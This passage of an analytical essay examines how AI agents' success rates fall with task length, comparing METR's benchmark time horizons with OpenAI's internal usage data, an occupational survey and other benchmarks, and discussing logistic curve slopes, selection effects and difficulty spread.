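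Agents' success at OpenAI also varied widely with the type of work. OpenAI gives three of the rates below. The other two, for technical questions and environments, come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Type of work | Success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
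| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Between August and October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

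Doubling the length of a task lowered success by 11 percentage points in October, while success on the best and worst types of work differs by 54 points. The types probably also differ in length, so the larger gap may not mean that type matters more than length. At slopes between 0.46 and 0.6, length alone would explain the 54 points if a typical inference task took 16 to 39 times as long as a typical monitoring task. That is possible if checking on a run takes a person ten minutes and writing inference code takes half a day.

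Conversely, differences in the mix of task types could account for the entire fall in success with length. Suppose that agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference tasks, regardless of length. If monitoring makes up 39% of the shorter band and 19% of the longer one, the overall success rates are 46% and 35%, the same as OpenAI reports for October.

OpenAI would have to publish success rates for each task type within each length band to separate the effects of type and length. If 79% of three-hour monitoring tasks succeeded but only 25% of three-hour inference tasks did, type would matter even among tasks of the same length.

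Some evidence for the high success rate on technical questions doesn't depend on the classifier. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were posting less in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical support. Several teams had also noticed fewer people coming to their office hours for help with experiments, and one team had stopped holding them.

The classifier may be less reliable for work whose faults appear late. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take considerable effort to correct. In Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), some OpenAI researchers describe poor agent output as "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone uses it at larger scale. If the classifier counts such work as successful, the true success rate is lower than the published one,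 and the gap is probably larger for code and experiments than for answers that a researcher can check immediately.

### Naam's case against benchmark horizons

Naam argues that charts of benchmark horizons mislead readers about what AI can do in real work, even if they correctly describe performance on the benchmarks. He compares the 80% horizons on METR's tasks with those inside OpenAI and Google.

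He begins with METR's 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. To extend the comparison to newer models, he uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's benchmark results into one score. Among the models METR has measured, each gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon, so he can use a newer model's score to estimate its horizon on METR's tasks.

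Naam's figures for real work come from OpenAI's data and from a similar chart that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model, which covers only one period. He puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark estimates are 41 and 33 times longer, or about six and nine hours. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI progress becomes extremely fast, overestimates the length of real tasks agents can handle by more than a factor of 100.

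Google's agents also seem to play a limited role in research so far. Google's safety and security report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although agents are automating some components with people still involved.

The gap is larger at 80% success than at 50% because OpenAI's October curve is flatter than METR's. A model with a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about eight hours, which is 30 times the 16 minutes calculated for OpenAI. At 50% success, the ratio is 18. Google's nine-minute figure alone isn't enough to calculate a slope. The corresponding 50% horizon would be about 45 minutes if the slope were 0.6, and 73 minutes if it were 0.46.

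Naam's 16 minutes matches the 80% horizon in the table, but he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools, and the table includes no such adjustment. Without it, his horizon would have been shorter than 16 minutes, which suggests that agents did worse on OpenAI's short tasks than a line through the two longer bands predicts. If so, the curve is flatter at short lengths, and extending the slope of 0.46 down to tasks of a few minutes would overstate success.

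### Whether the gap is growing

Naam also argues that real work is falling further behind the benchmarks. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend predicts.

The 50% horizon calculated from the success rates grew from 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon grew only from 13 to 16 minutes. At that rate, it would take about 19 months to double. The curve became flatter, so most of the improvement appears on longer tasks.

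The slow growth at 80% is much less certain than the faster growth at 50%. Because of rounding alone, the 80% horizon could have been anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes in March and from 13 to 21 minutes in October, so it may have more than doubled or fallen slightly. If the slope was 0.6 in both months, fitting the two bands together makes both horizons double about every 3.6 months, the same rate reported for the best models on METR's newer tasks. The ratio between the two horizons would then stay constant.

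Naam had more of OpenAI's data than these four percentages, and his result may well be right. But a widening gap at 80% success would mean that agents remain unreliable on short tasks, and they could still be improving at long ones. Someone who can check an agent's work and discard the failures may care more about the 50% horizon, while someone who has to trust the result will care more about the 80% horizon.

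### Familiar experts

One objection to Naam's comparison is that the two sets of horizons measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates may assume a researcher who already knows it. Naam acknowledges this and estimates that it could account for up to a tenfold difference. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference leaves real horizons 3.3 times shorter than the benchmark estimate at OpenAI and 4.1 times shorter at Google.

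The contractors in METR's small experiment took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Applying that range to Naam's ratios leaves a gap of about 2 to 7 times at OpenAI and 2 to 8 times at Google. At 50% success, correcting by a factor of 18 would raise OpenAI's 2.2 hours to about 40 hours and remove the gap.

This reply works only if OpenAI's estimates describe someone familiar with the work. OpenAI's phrase "a human" could just as well mean a skilled newcomer, and then the comparison with METR would need no correction. If several researchers and several contractors estimated times for the same sample of requests, their answers would show which group's times the published estimates resemble. Either way, a uniform difference in speed would not change the slope.

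### Unclear requests

Another reply is that nobody could complete some requests. A researcher may leave out a necessary fact, ask for something impossible, or give the agent a tool that doesn't work. METR removes such faults from its tasks where it finds them, but in usage data, requests with these faults count as failures.

The next table shows the agents' success in October after excluding some share of requests, which are assumed to have failed for these reasons regardless of length.

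| Share of requests that must fail | Slope β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 0.50 | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 0.55 | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |

Removing impossible requests lengthens the 80% horizon most and brings the slope closer to METR's. Correcting wrong answers in a benchmark's key has a similar effect. But even if 20% of requests were impossible, removing them would leave the 80% horizon about 11 times shorter than METR's eight hours. Naam already allowed for unclear requests in his 16-minute figure, so reducing his factor of 33 for the same reason would count them twice.

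It is also debatable whether unclear requests should be removed. Lee points out that in real workplaces it often isn't clear what needs doing, and goals may change as people work. People may also disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well. A capable colleague would notice missing information and ask for it, so an agent that guesses and produces the wrong thing has failed at part of the job. Results that exclude every unclear request would therefore show how well agents carry out instructions, while results that include them give a better idea of how useful the agents are in practice.

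A truly impossible request is different, because no colleague could complete it either. To separate the two, OpenAI could give a sample of failed requests to people with no other information and count how many they can complete, with and without the chance to ask questions.

### Why usage data doesn't contain a fair sample

METR chooses which tasks every agent attempts, but OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate. They are likely to delegate the long tasks they expect the agent to complete and do the rest themselves. Suppose half of all six-hour tasks suit an agent, and it completes 60% of those but only 10% of the others. It would complete 35% of six-hour tasks if researchers delegated all of them, but 60% if they delegated only the suitable ones. That 60% would be higher than the 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks, even if the agent was worse at long tasks on average.

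Selection may instead lower success on short tasks. Explaining a simple ten-minute job can take as long as doing it, so researchers may do the simple jobs themselves and delegate the awkward ones. This would help explain why the 80% horizons are only nine and 16 minutes. Selection among both short and long tasks would make the curve flatter than if agents received every task.

High-level planning accounted for a minimal share of the text that agents produced in OpenAI's September data. Infobae reports that the researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas they identified behind GPT-6 Astra. The agents' success rates therefore mostly measure how well they carry out and check research that people have already planned.

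Researchers can also correct an agent before it fails. If half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed help in October, agents that completed 35% of these tasks alone would have completed 70% when helped ones are included. The 50% horizon would then be between 15 and 20 hours instead of 2.2. An agent that needs one correction in six hours may be nearly as useful as one that needs none, but METR's method would count that task as a failure. Correction also makes success fall more slowly with task length if people watch long tasks more closely than short ones.

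People give agents different tasks as models improve. OpenAI warns that some of the rise in success since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. In its September data, researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which are probably harder, but also more technical help and monitoring, which agents do well. These changes could have raised or lowered the success rate.

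A moderate change in the mix of tasks can have a large effect on the overall success rate, even if the agents don't improve. If monitoring tasks succeed 79% of the time and all other tasks 30%, raising monitoring's share of tasks from 10% to 30% lifts overall success from 35% to 45%. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because the mix can also change within each group.

Heavier use could instead hide improvement in the agents. From May to October, agents' running time per researcher grew from half a working day to 5.7 working days per calendar day. By October, two-thirds of researchers were running four or more agents at once at peak times. Someone with several agents available loses little by trying a task that will probably fail, so success rates could fall because researchers are trying harder tasks.

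This also explains how agents can be valuable while failing at most long tasks. In an OpenAI survey that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. A researcher who can quickly recognize a bad result may gain more from the successes than they lose on the failures.

### Research questions chosen by other people

An experiment avoids most of these selection effects if someone other than the user chooses the task and nobody corrects the agent midway. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes one such experiment, by a team based at Princeton and researchers from the UK AI Security Institute. Agents tried to answer the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers, as written down by the papers' authors. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars for computing and model use. The original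 authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

Task length alone could explain the failures, so they don't show that open-ended research is harder for agents than other work of the same length. The original authors had spent months on their questions. If each question took 500 hours, an agent with a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would succeed about 10% of the time, and two such agents would both fail about 80% of the time. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question.

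The records of the agents' work are more informative than the two rejections. The reviewers found some of the proposed directions impressive, but the agents soon abandoned these after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When their automated reviews found problems that the experts later raised too, the agents added caveats instead of trying another approach. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of the budget for model use unspent. The agents made their worst decisions early, so a shorter version of the project might have gone wrong in the same way.

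## Whether one curve shape fits every domain

The claim that one curve shape fits every domain has three versions. The weakest is that success follows a logistic curve in every domain, but each domain has its own horizon and slope. A stronger version is that the slope is also the same everywhere, so domains differ only in their horizons. The strongest is that a single pooled curve predicts success at a given task length in any domain.

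### The logistic shape

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks of TH1.1, with results from 26 models. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve f:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

The curve f is the same for every model. It can bend but can't fall, so a longer task is never easier on average. To test the formula, the researchers fitted it to four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every family. The flexible curve beat the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures, as did a more elaborate version that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

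The fitted curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so a model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both grew tenfold. Most of the gain in accuracy came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the flexible and straight versions are nearly the same.

A domain's slope may therefore depend on which lengths its benchmark covers. Suppose that, for one kind of work, the log odds of success fall by 0.1 per doubling of task length between 2 and 30 minutes and by 0.6 per doubling at all other lengths. A benchmark of 2-to-30-minute tasks would show a slope of 0.1, and one of tasks from 30 minutes to 8 hours would show 0.6. A benchmark that runs from 30 seconds to 8 hours would show an average slope of 0.4 between its shortest and longest tasks.

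The flat stretch is probably specific to METR's tasks. Many LiveCodeBench problems have estimated times below 30 minutes, yet success on that benchmark falls steeply with task length. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason why the straight-line relation should continue for tasks longer than METR's, where the curve could be unusually flat or steep.

A simpler alternative to the logistic comes from Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Ord supposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. This is the rule qⁿ for repeated steps, applied to human time, and it gives every agent a half-life equal to its 50% horizon:

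p = 2^(−t/h)

Ord judged that this curve fits METR's early results roughly as well as the logistic does, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. The next table compares the two curves for an agent with a one-hour horizon.

| Human time | Constant failure rate | Logistic, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 23% |
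| 16 hours | 0.002% | 8% |

The curves are hard to tell apart near the horizon but differ greatly far beyond it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* fitted both kinds of curve to its puzzles, and the two fits gave nearly the same ranking of models and similar horizons. The paper uses the logistic as a convenient summary, not as a description of how a model's reasoning breaks down.

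A constant failure rate can't fit every domain because it fixes the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon at 3.1. The ratio is usually four to six in software and about 2.1 at Project Euler's median slope. A logistic curve can match both because its slope can vary.

Outside software, few data sets could reveal a departure from a logistic curve. The computer-use slopes come from only two or three groups of tasks. The largest study of office and professional work has thousands of tasks, but most of its success rates lie between 44% and 67%, where a logistic curve is almost straight. The choice of curve is becoming more important even in software, where METR finds that its results are more sensitive to modelling decisions as its task suite saturates.

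### How difficulty spread flattens a curve

If the difficulty of tasks of the same length follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, measured in log odds, the slope of the average curve is approximately

β = s / √(1 + 0.346 σ²)

Here s is the slope the agent would have if all tasks of the same length were equally difficult. The constant 0.346 comes from approximating the logistic curve with a cumulative normal curve. The table uses s = 1.2, and its second column converts the spread in difficulty into task length. With a standard deviation of 3, a task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard as an average task 5.7 times as long.

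| Standard deviation σ | Equivalent ratio of lengths | Slope of the average curve | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.03 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.78 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 0.59 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 18 | 0.39 | 12 |

With a standard deviation of 3, a slope of 1.2 shrinks to about 0.6, METR's value for software.

Repeated runs show that METR's tasks vary widely in difficulty even when they are similar in length. Nguyen and Fithian grouped the runs by model and task. If every run were independent and success depended only on the task's length, the runs would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of the groups, but this happens in 83%. The expected figure is already high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model. The contrast is greater near the horizon, where six independent runs with a 50% chance of success would all succeed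 or all fail only 3% of the time.

Some of this agreement remains after accounting for each task's difficulty. For example, a model's training may have covered a particular library, so that the model succeeds every time on a task that equally strong models fail. Nguyen and Fithian's elaborate version includes a separate term for such matches between a model and a task.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated the spread directly. In his item-response model, a task's difficulty depends on its human time plus a random part. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long, and a task two standard deviations harder is as hard as one roughly 23 times as long. By the formula above, a spread of 4.7 times would reduce an underlying slope of about 1 to 0.6.

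Moss argues that this spread makes METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long. He distinguishes an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length from an 80% chance on a random task of that length. The second is the more useful standard because users rarely know in advance whether a task is unusually hard. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reported an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Moss estimates 21 minutes for average tasks and 0.8 minutes for random ones.

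METR's method already allows for much of the spread. A METR researcher replied to Moss that the fitted curve includes every attempt at tasks of a given length, hard or easy, so it is closer to the random-task standard. The formula supports this. If the model's 50% horizon is about an hour, a 4.7-fold spread shortens its 80% horizon from 21 minutes to about 12, close to METR's 15. Most of the drop to 0.8 minutes must therefore come from other parts of Moss's model.

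The spread in difficulty may also be too large. A statistician who works with METR pointed out that Moss treats estimated human times like measured ones, so errors in the estimates count as differences in difficulty. The statistician's model, which kept estimated and measured times separate, gave recent AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

A steep measured slope limits how much difficulty can vary among tasks that take people equally long. Even if success depended perfectly on difficulty, a spread of 4.7 times would keep the measured slope below about 0.75. Project Euler's median slope is 1.3, which under the formula allows a spread of at most about 2.5 times. If Moss's estimate is right, puzzles that take people equally long must therefore be much more alike in difficulty than METR's software tasks are.

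### Whether domains share a slope

Nguyen and Fithian compared two versions of METR's formula on METR's task suite, one that gives each of 26 models its own slope and one that gives them all the same slope. The version with a common slope predicted unseen tasks better on 11 of the 12 measures. This suggests that many of the apparent differences between models' slopes in software are noise. The comparison used only one set of tasks, so it doesn't test whether domains share a slope.

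The measured slopes differ too much across domains to support a single value. GPT-5's slope is 0.56 on METR's original suite and 1.08 on Project Euler, and most of the human times for both come from people who did the tasks. The curve for LiveCodeBench is steeper still, while the strongest models' slopes on GPQA Diamond are below 0.25 and the curves for video are nearly flat.

Measured slopes can differ between domains even if success depends equally sharply on difficulty in each. By the formula for spread, GPT-5 could have an underlying slope of 1.2 in both domains if the standard deviation of difficulty were about 3 in software and 0.8 on Project Euler. Running the agent several times on each task could test this, because a larger spread would produce more tasks that it always solves or always fails, and fewer with mixed results.

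*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), is the widest comparison of occupations. They took 6,648 text-based tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what workers do, and wrote up to two realistic examples of each. Five language models from a set of 41 answered each example. People with experience of the job estimated how long the task takes and rated the answers from 1 to 9. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least 7, meaning a manager would accept it without edits.

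Success fell very gradually with task length. For all tasks together, the log odds of success fell by 0.27 each time length grew tenfold. Multiplying that by 0.301 gives the slope per doubling, about 0.08. The table shows slopes per doubling for six of the 22 job families, converted in the same way. A negative slope means that success rose with length.

| Job family | Average human time | Success | Slope β | Standard error |
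|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 2.9 hours | 66% | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Architecture and engineering | 21.3 hours | 55% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Computer and mathematical | 20.2 hours | 56% | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Business and financial operations | 13.7 hours | 56% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 3.8 hours | 65% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Legal | 10.1 hours | 50% | −0.02 | 0.06 |

Given their standard errors, the results from Mertens and colleagues are only weak evidence that the slope of success against task length differs between job families. If all 22 families shared a single slope, chance would produce differences as large as the ones they found about one time in nine. In 11 of the families, the slope is statistically indistinguishable from zero, often because the family has few answers. Mertens and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the slopes differ sharply and that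 the relation between success and length is "not portable" between families.

The gap between the survey and METR's suite is much harder to attribute to chance. When Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data, the log odds of success fell by 0.33 per doubling of task length (1.08 per tenfold increase), four times the survey's value. Their figure is lower than METR's own 0.6 per doubling, presumably because they fitted weak and strong models together. Leaving out the shortest tasks hardly changed the result.

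The survey's computer and mathematical jobs are the closest to METR's suite, and their slope is 0.09. The type of test therefore seems to affect the slope at least as much as the occupation does. METR's agents run programs and must produce a result that passes a check. The survey's models wrote a single answer of up to 700 words from a prompt that contained all the necessary information. A worker may spend most of a 20-hour task gathering that information, in which case the reported time includes work the model never had to do, much as a video's running time includes footage that isn't needed to answer a question about it.

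Inaccurate data probably explain only part of the gap. Mertens and colleagues calculate that workers' time estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to account for all of it. Random mistakes in the ratings would also flatten the curve, but they would have to reverse more than a third of the ratings to shrink 0.33 to 0.08 by themselves.

With slopes this shallow, the logistic formula produces time horizons of little practical use. The survey's overall curve crosses 50% success at a task length of about 100 hours and 80% at about three seconds, which is shorter than any task in the survey.

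### What a pooled curve hides

A pooled curve can mislead even when every domain follows a logistic curve with the same slope. In the next example, an agent has a slope of 1.2 in both domains, but its horizon is 2 minutes in one and 128 minutes in the other. The last column is the average success rate when both domains have the same number of tasks at each length.

| Human time | Domain with 2-minute horizon | Domain with 128-minute horizon | Both together |
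|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 50% | 99.9% | 75% |
| 8 minutes | 8% | 99% | 54% |
| 16 minutes | 3% | 97% | 50% |
| 32 minutes | 1% | 92% | 46% |
| 128 minutes | 0.1% | 50% | 25% |

Between 8 and 32 minutes, the pooled success rate falls only from 54% to 46%, a slope of about 0.15 per doubling of task length. Length therefore seems almost irrelevant over that range, although it matters a great deal within each domain. The pooled curve correctly shows an average success rate of 50% on 16-minute tasks, but the agent nearly always fails them in one domain and nearly always succeeds in the other.

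The pooled curve is also not logistic. It falls steeply near 2 minutes, levels off, and falls steeply again near 128 minutes. A flat stretch in a benchmark's curve can therefore be a sign that the benchmark combines different kinds of task. Such a mixture could explain the flat stretch in METR's data, but there are other possible causes, such as a change in the type of task between 2 and 30 minutes. Comparing models would help test this. If a mixture of domains were the cause, and horizons in all of them grew together, the flat stretch would move to longer tasks as models improved.

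Pooling domains can also create a slope when neither domain has one. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks in one domain and 20% in another, regardless of length. If the tasks in the first domain take 5 minutes and those in the second take 80 minutes, the pooled slope is about 0.7.

Horizons differ so much between domains that pooling them into one curve gives badly wrong predictions. METR (2026) reports a software horizon 40 to 100 times as long as the computer-use horizon. With a slope of 0.6 in both domains, a computer-use task as long as the software horizon has a success rate of only 2 to 4%, while the software curve would predict 50%.

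Researchers can make a pooled curve look more regular by measuring length separately within each kind of task. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a test environment for interactive assistants, measured the length of 120 tasks by the number of actions in the best available solution, then rescaled the lengths within each of six task families. Across eight models, success was 43 percentage points lower on the longest tasks than on the shortest (95% interval: 29 to 58 points).

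That result is good evidence that success is lower on longer tasks in several kinds of work, though *InteractiveWorld* doesn't claim that length causes the failures. The rescaling removes the information needed to predict success in a new domain. A task halfway along the scale could take 10 actions in one family and 50 in another, so the pooled curve can't give the success rate for a 30-action task.

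The Epoch Capabilities Index compares models across domains without a common curve for task length, and Nguyen and Fithian calculate a similar ability score from METR's tasks. After rescaling, their score matches METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the horizons from their own flexible curve do. METR's horizons may therefore be better as a general ranking of ability than as exact task lengths. But a five-point gain in an ability score, unlike an hour of human work, has no obvious meaning outside the tests.

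### Slope and endurance

A shallow slope might suggest that agents in that domain become less likely to fail as they progress through a task. Ord originally proposed a constant failure rate but, according to Zhao, concluded in 2026 that the rate probably declines during a task, because later analyses had found that success falls more slowly with length than a constant rate predicts.

Averaging over different tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent's failure rate never changes during a task, but its half-life is 15 minutes on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. It completes 51% of one-hour tasks, 46% of two-hour tasks and 42% of four-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, doubling the length from one hour to two would reduce success from 51% to 26%. The drop is much smaller here because nearly all the successes are on the easier tasks, and by two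 hours the agent fails almost all of the harder ones. The averaged results can therefore look as if the agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it works.

Ord had noted this possibility in his original paper. He also applied it to people, whose success in METR's data fell more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was above 20%. That could mean people are better at correcting their mistakes, or only that the group included people of different abilities.

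Zhao proves that the ambiguity can't be resolved from the curve alone. Any logistic curve with a slope of 0.69 or less can come from tasks on which the agent's failure rate stays constant, provided the rate differs between tasks in the right way. The same curve can also come from tasks on which the rate rises and, if the slope is below 0.69, from tasks on which it falls. Measuring the curve more accurately would not help, because all three cases give exactly the same success rate at every length.

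This range includes METR's 0.6 for software, the 0.4 to 0.6 estimated from most of the computer-use data, and the much shallower slopes for video and office work. None of these values shows that an agent stays on task better in one domain than in another.

Steeper slopes are more informative because, in Zhao's model, a slope above 0.69 rules out a constant or falling failure rate, as long as the spread of difficulty is the same at every length. Most of the Project Euler slopes are above 0.69, but that may be because the longer puzzles are harder for the agent from the start.
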